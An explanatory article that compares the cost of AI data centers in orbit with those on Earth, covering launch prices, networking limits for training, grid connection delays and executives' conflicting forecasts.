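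The three mass estimates are fairly close, but the highest spacecraft cost is about 15 times the lowest. Some of that gap is due to timing, because Nishball and colleagues price a small system at 2026 costs, while the other two estimates are based on a future factory making satellites by the thousand. Starlink shows that mass production can make satellites much cheaper, but its satellites don't carry radiators and solar arrays as large as an AI rack needs.

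Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, gives a much higher break-even launch price of around $500 per kilogram in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*. He argues that orbit also saves money on batteries, backup power and chillers. At that price, though, launching Harper's reference design would cost $20.7 million per megawatt, more than the total cost, excluding computers, of Forethought's most expensive terrestrial data center. To compete with grid power, Johnston would need a much lighter satellite, weighing no more than about 17 kg per kilowatt with Forethought's cheapest spacecraft hardware and no spares.

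### Which jobs the chips can do

All these cost models treat a chip in orbit as equal to a chip on Earth. That may be true for inference, in which a trained model answers requests, but training a large model requires thousands of chips to combine their results after every step, and a slow network leaves them idle.

Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks in a data center on Earth with 8,000 satellites carrying one rack each. On the ground, layers of switches connect every rack to every other. In orbit, each satellite has laser links only to its nearest neighbors, four in a flat formation or six in a cube. Van Berkel compares the networks by their bisection bandwidth, the amount of data that can pass each second between one half of the computers and the other. It is 28,800 terabytes per second on the ground, 10 in the cube and 2.25 in the flat formation.

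For a model with a trillion parameters, the computers perform about 500,000 operations for every byte that crosses the middle of the network. The cube can therefore manage at most

10 × 10¹² bytes per second × 500,000 = 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

The racks on the ground deliver about 2 × 10²¹, or 400 times as many. Van Berkel concludes that training in orbit would cost more than 100 times as much, and calls this a rough indication.

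The result depends heavily on the speed of the links. Van Berkel uses Starlink's 100 gigabits per second, but Google wants 10 terabits, 100 times faster. By the same formula, links that fast would bring the cube to about a quarter of the speed on the ground, so training would cost about four times as much, before counting the longer delays as data hops between satellites. Even with the faster links, Van Berkel considers cost-effective training within ten years optimistic.

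Inference needs none of this if the model fits on one satellite, and van Berkel thinks inference in orbit is promising. The property firm JLL, by contrast, considers training better suited to orbit than inference because training is less urgent, according to Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026).

JLL's objection is about how long a user will wait, while van Berkel's is about how much data the chips exchange. The wait seems the easier problem. Nishball and colleagues estimate that relaying a signal between satellites can add 30 to 80 milliseconds each way, which few people would notice in a chatbot's reply. Non-urgent inference, such as summarizing a large archive overnight, would avoid both problems.

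### What a grid connection is worth

The models above compare costs as if both data centers could open on the same day. In many places, a new data center on Earth would wait years for power. A grid connection takes about seven years in Northern Virginia, according to Nishball and colleagues. In Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, the average wait is seven to ten years, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *The $200/kg Threshold*.

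Waiting is expensive because AI computing earns so much. Nishball and colleagues put the revenue at $12 million to $13 million per megawatt per year, and estimate that opening a 200-megawatt data center six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million. At that rate, opening a one-gigawatt data center a year early is worth $4 billion to $5 billion. In Forethought's model, an orbital data center costs $10.6 billion more than one on grid power if launch costs $250 per kilogram, so opening two to three years sooner would make up the difference.

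On that arithmetic, a seven-year queue would justify going to orbit well before launch reached $100 per kilogram. But a company that can't get a grid connection can instead install gas turbines or solar panels on site, as xAI did in Memphis, where it opened a data center in 122 days, according to Forethought. Nishball and colleagues estimate that on-site power costs $110 to $170 per megawatt-hour, while grid power in major US markets can already cost around $150. They expect on-site generation to supply half of new AI data center capacity by 2028.

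Forethought's cheapest option on Earth, solar with gas backup, avoids the wait for a grid connection. The comparison should therefore credit orbit only for avoiding delays that on-site power can't, such as turbine shortages, air-quality permitting and local opposition. Forethought cites an estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects by mid-2025.

Companies would also have to wait to build in orbit, since nobody can yet buy a launch at $250 per kilogram. A company that joined a seven-year queue today would get its connection in late 2033, before Google projects that launches will reach $200 per kilogram.

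Nishball and colleagues argue that chip production, not electricity, will limit AI computing for the next few years. They estimate that data center capacity outside China could grow from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to as much as 338 gigawatts in 2030. A company with more power than chips has little reason to put its chips in orbit, where nobody can repair them.

### The public dispute

Google's executives seem to disagree widely. Amanda Peterson Corio, the company's head of data center energy, put the cost in orbit at up to 100 times the cost on Earth at a conference in Napa Valley, a few weeks after the first Suncatcher satellite launched. "Let's explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial," she said, according to The Information. TechRadar reports that she argued the United States has enough power and that the real bottlenecks are permits and grid studies.

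Travis Beals, who leads Suncatcher, told NPR on launch day that he didn't expect orbital computing to become cheaper than computing on Earth within five years. His team has said it could become economical by 2035, but he told Semafor that "there's no certainty" (*Google wants to build solar-powered data centers in space*). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expects data centers in space to seem more normal in "a decade or so", according to IBM.

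These statements are compatible because Corio was comparing ways to power data centers now, while Beals and Pichai were talking about the 2030s. Google can reasonably fund a small experiment in orbit while spending nearly all its money on data centers on Earth.

Elon Musk's forecasts are harder to reconcile with the rest. He has said space will be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. Nishball and colleagues quote his February 2026 prediction that within five years SpaceX would launch more AI computing every year than the total on Earth. According to TechRadar, he has also posted that SpaceX's monthly additions in orbit will probably overtake those on Earth around the end of 2028.

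SpaceX's prospectus is much more careful. It warns of "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies" and says that orbital data centers might never become commercially viable. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning isn't a forecast of failure. But the schedule is short. According to Axios, SpaceX has told investors it hopes to run its first test in orbit by the end of 2027. Even if it does, it will have only about a year to reach the scale Musk predicts.

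Much of Musk's argument depends on his expectation that shortages of power, turbines and permits will make data centers on Earth slow to build and expensive. When Nishball and colleagues model those conditions, orbit comes close to cost parity in the early 2030s instead of 2040. Corio also sees permits as a bottleneck, but she thinks companies can get past it. According to TechRadar, Google prepays for grid upgrades in more than nine states and has stopped asking local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements.

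Other forecasts vary widely. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the idea "ridiculous" under current conditions. Jeff Bezos has predicted that orbital data centers will become cost-effective within 20 years, according to Gadget Review's *Google Launches Data Centers Into Space to Power AI’s Endless Hunger*. Phil Metzger, a physicist at the University of Central Florida, originally expected it to take 30 to 50 years, but two sets of calculations gave him 10 to 11, according to Gizmodo's *Jeff Bezos's New AI Hardware Startup Isn't Even His Biggest Moonshot*. The consulting firm BCG estimates that satellites could capture 10 to 15% of the AI data center market by 2040.

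Several of these people have money at stake. Musk wants to sell launches and orbital computing, and Altman's company competes with Musk's. Bezos's Blue Origin has applied to launch more than 50,000 of its own data center satellites. In November 2026, Google hired Blue Origin to launch Suncatcher satellites, each with about the capacity of one data center rack, according to Slashdot's *Google Signs Deal With Blue Origin to Send Satellite Data Centers* (2026).

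### Whether 100 times is plausible

Corio's figure is easy to test against current launch prices. At Falcon 9's list price of about $3,170 per kilogram, a gigawatt of Harper's reference design would cost

41,400,000 kg × $3,170 = $131 billion

to launch. At the $7,000 per kilogram that small customers pay to share a rocket, it would cost $290 billion. These figures are about 3 to 8 times Forethought's total for a terrestrial data center, so launch alone comes nowhere near 100 times.

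A hundred times the cost of Forethought's grid-powered data center would be about $3.8 trillion per gigawatt. Subtracting the highest launch bill leaves more than $3.4 trillion, or about $3.4 million per kilowatt, for computers and spacecraft. According to TechRadar, the short seller Jim Chanos took Corio's remark to mean $5 trillion, which implies a cost of $50 billion on the ground.

Custom space hardware can cost that much. The International Space Station's radiators cost $340 million to $500 million and remove 70 kilowatts of heat, according to Nishball and colleagues. That is $4.9 million to $7.1 million per kilowatt, or 130 to 190 times the cost per kilowatt of Forethought's terrestrial data center, including its computers.

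Launch also costs far more per kilowatt for a small satellite. Starcloud's first satellite weighs 60 kg and carries one 700-watt chip. At the shared-rocket price, launch alone would cost $420,000, or $600,000 per kilowatt, which is 16 times the total cost per kilowatt on Earth. Google's prototype supplies about one kilowatt, so it would reach Corio's ratio if its total cost, including development, were about $3.8 million.

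So 100 times is believable for a prototype, but much too high for a satellite from a production line. Nishball and colleagues estimate a ratio of about four in 2026, even though they assume an expensive spacecraft. Some of the confusion may come from an expert's comment to NPR, reported in Free Press Journal's *Space-Based Data Centres Could Cost Up To 100 Times More* (2026), that tasks such as servicing hardware are 10 or perhaps 100 times more costly and complex in orbit. That is a reason not to repair satellites, and all the models above already assume no repairs.

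An orbital data center could also make money without being the cheapest option. SpaceX's chief financial officer told investors that new computing pays for itself in under a year at current rental rates, TechRadar reports. If that lasted, a satellite with a five-year life could cost up to five times as much as a terrestrial system and still recover its cost. But at Nishball and colleagues' revenue figure, their 2026 satellite would earn only $60 million to $65 million per megawatt over five years, less than half of the about $134 million it would cost to build and launch.

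### When launch stops deciding the result

If a satellite weighs 41.4 kg per kilowatt, launching a gigawatt at about $620 per kilogram costs as much as the computers, which Forethought puts at $25.6 billion. Above that price, launch is the largest expense. At about $270 to $410 per kilogram, launch costs as much as all of a terrestrial data center's costs besides computers. Above that range, orbit would be more expensive even if the spacecraft were free. Only a much lighter design or the value of opening earlier could make up the difference.

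At Google's launch price of $200 per kilogram, the cost of the spacecraft matters about as much as the cost of launch. Forethought's lowest implied spacecraft cost differs from Harper's by $4.7 billion per gigawatt, equivalent to a change of about $115 per kilogram in the launch price.

At launch prices below roughly $60 per kilogram, launching the satellites costs less than a tenth as much as the computers. Having to buy 10% more chips would then cost an operator more than free launches from SpaceX would save.
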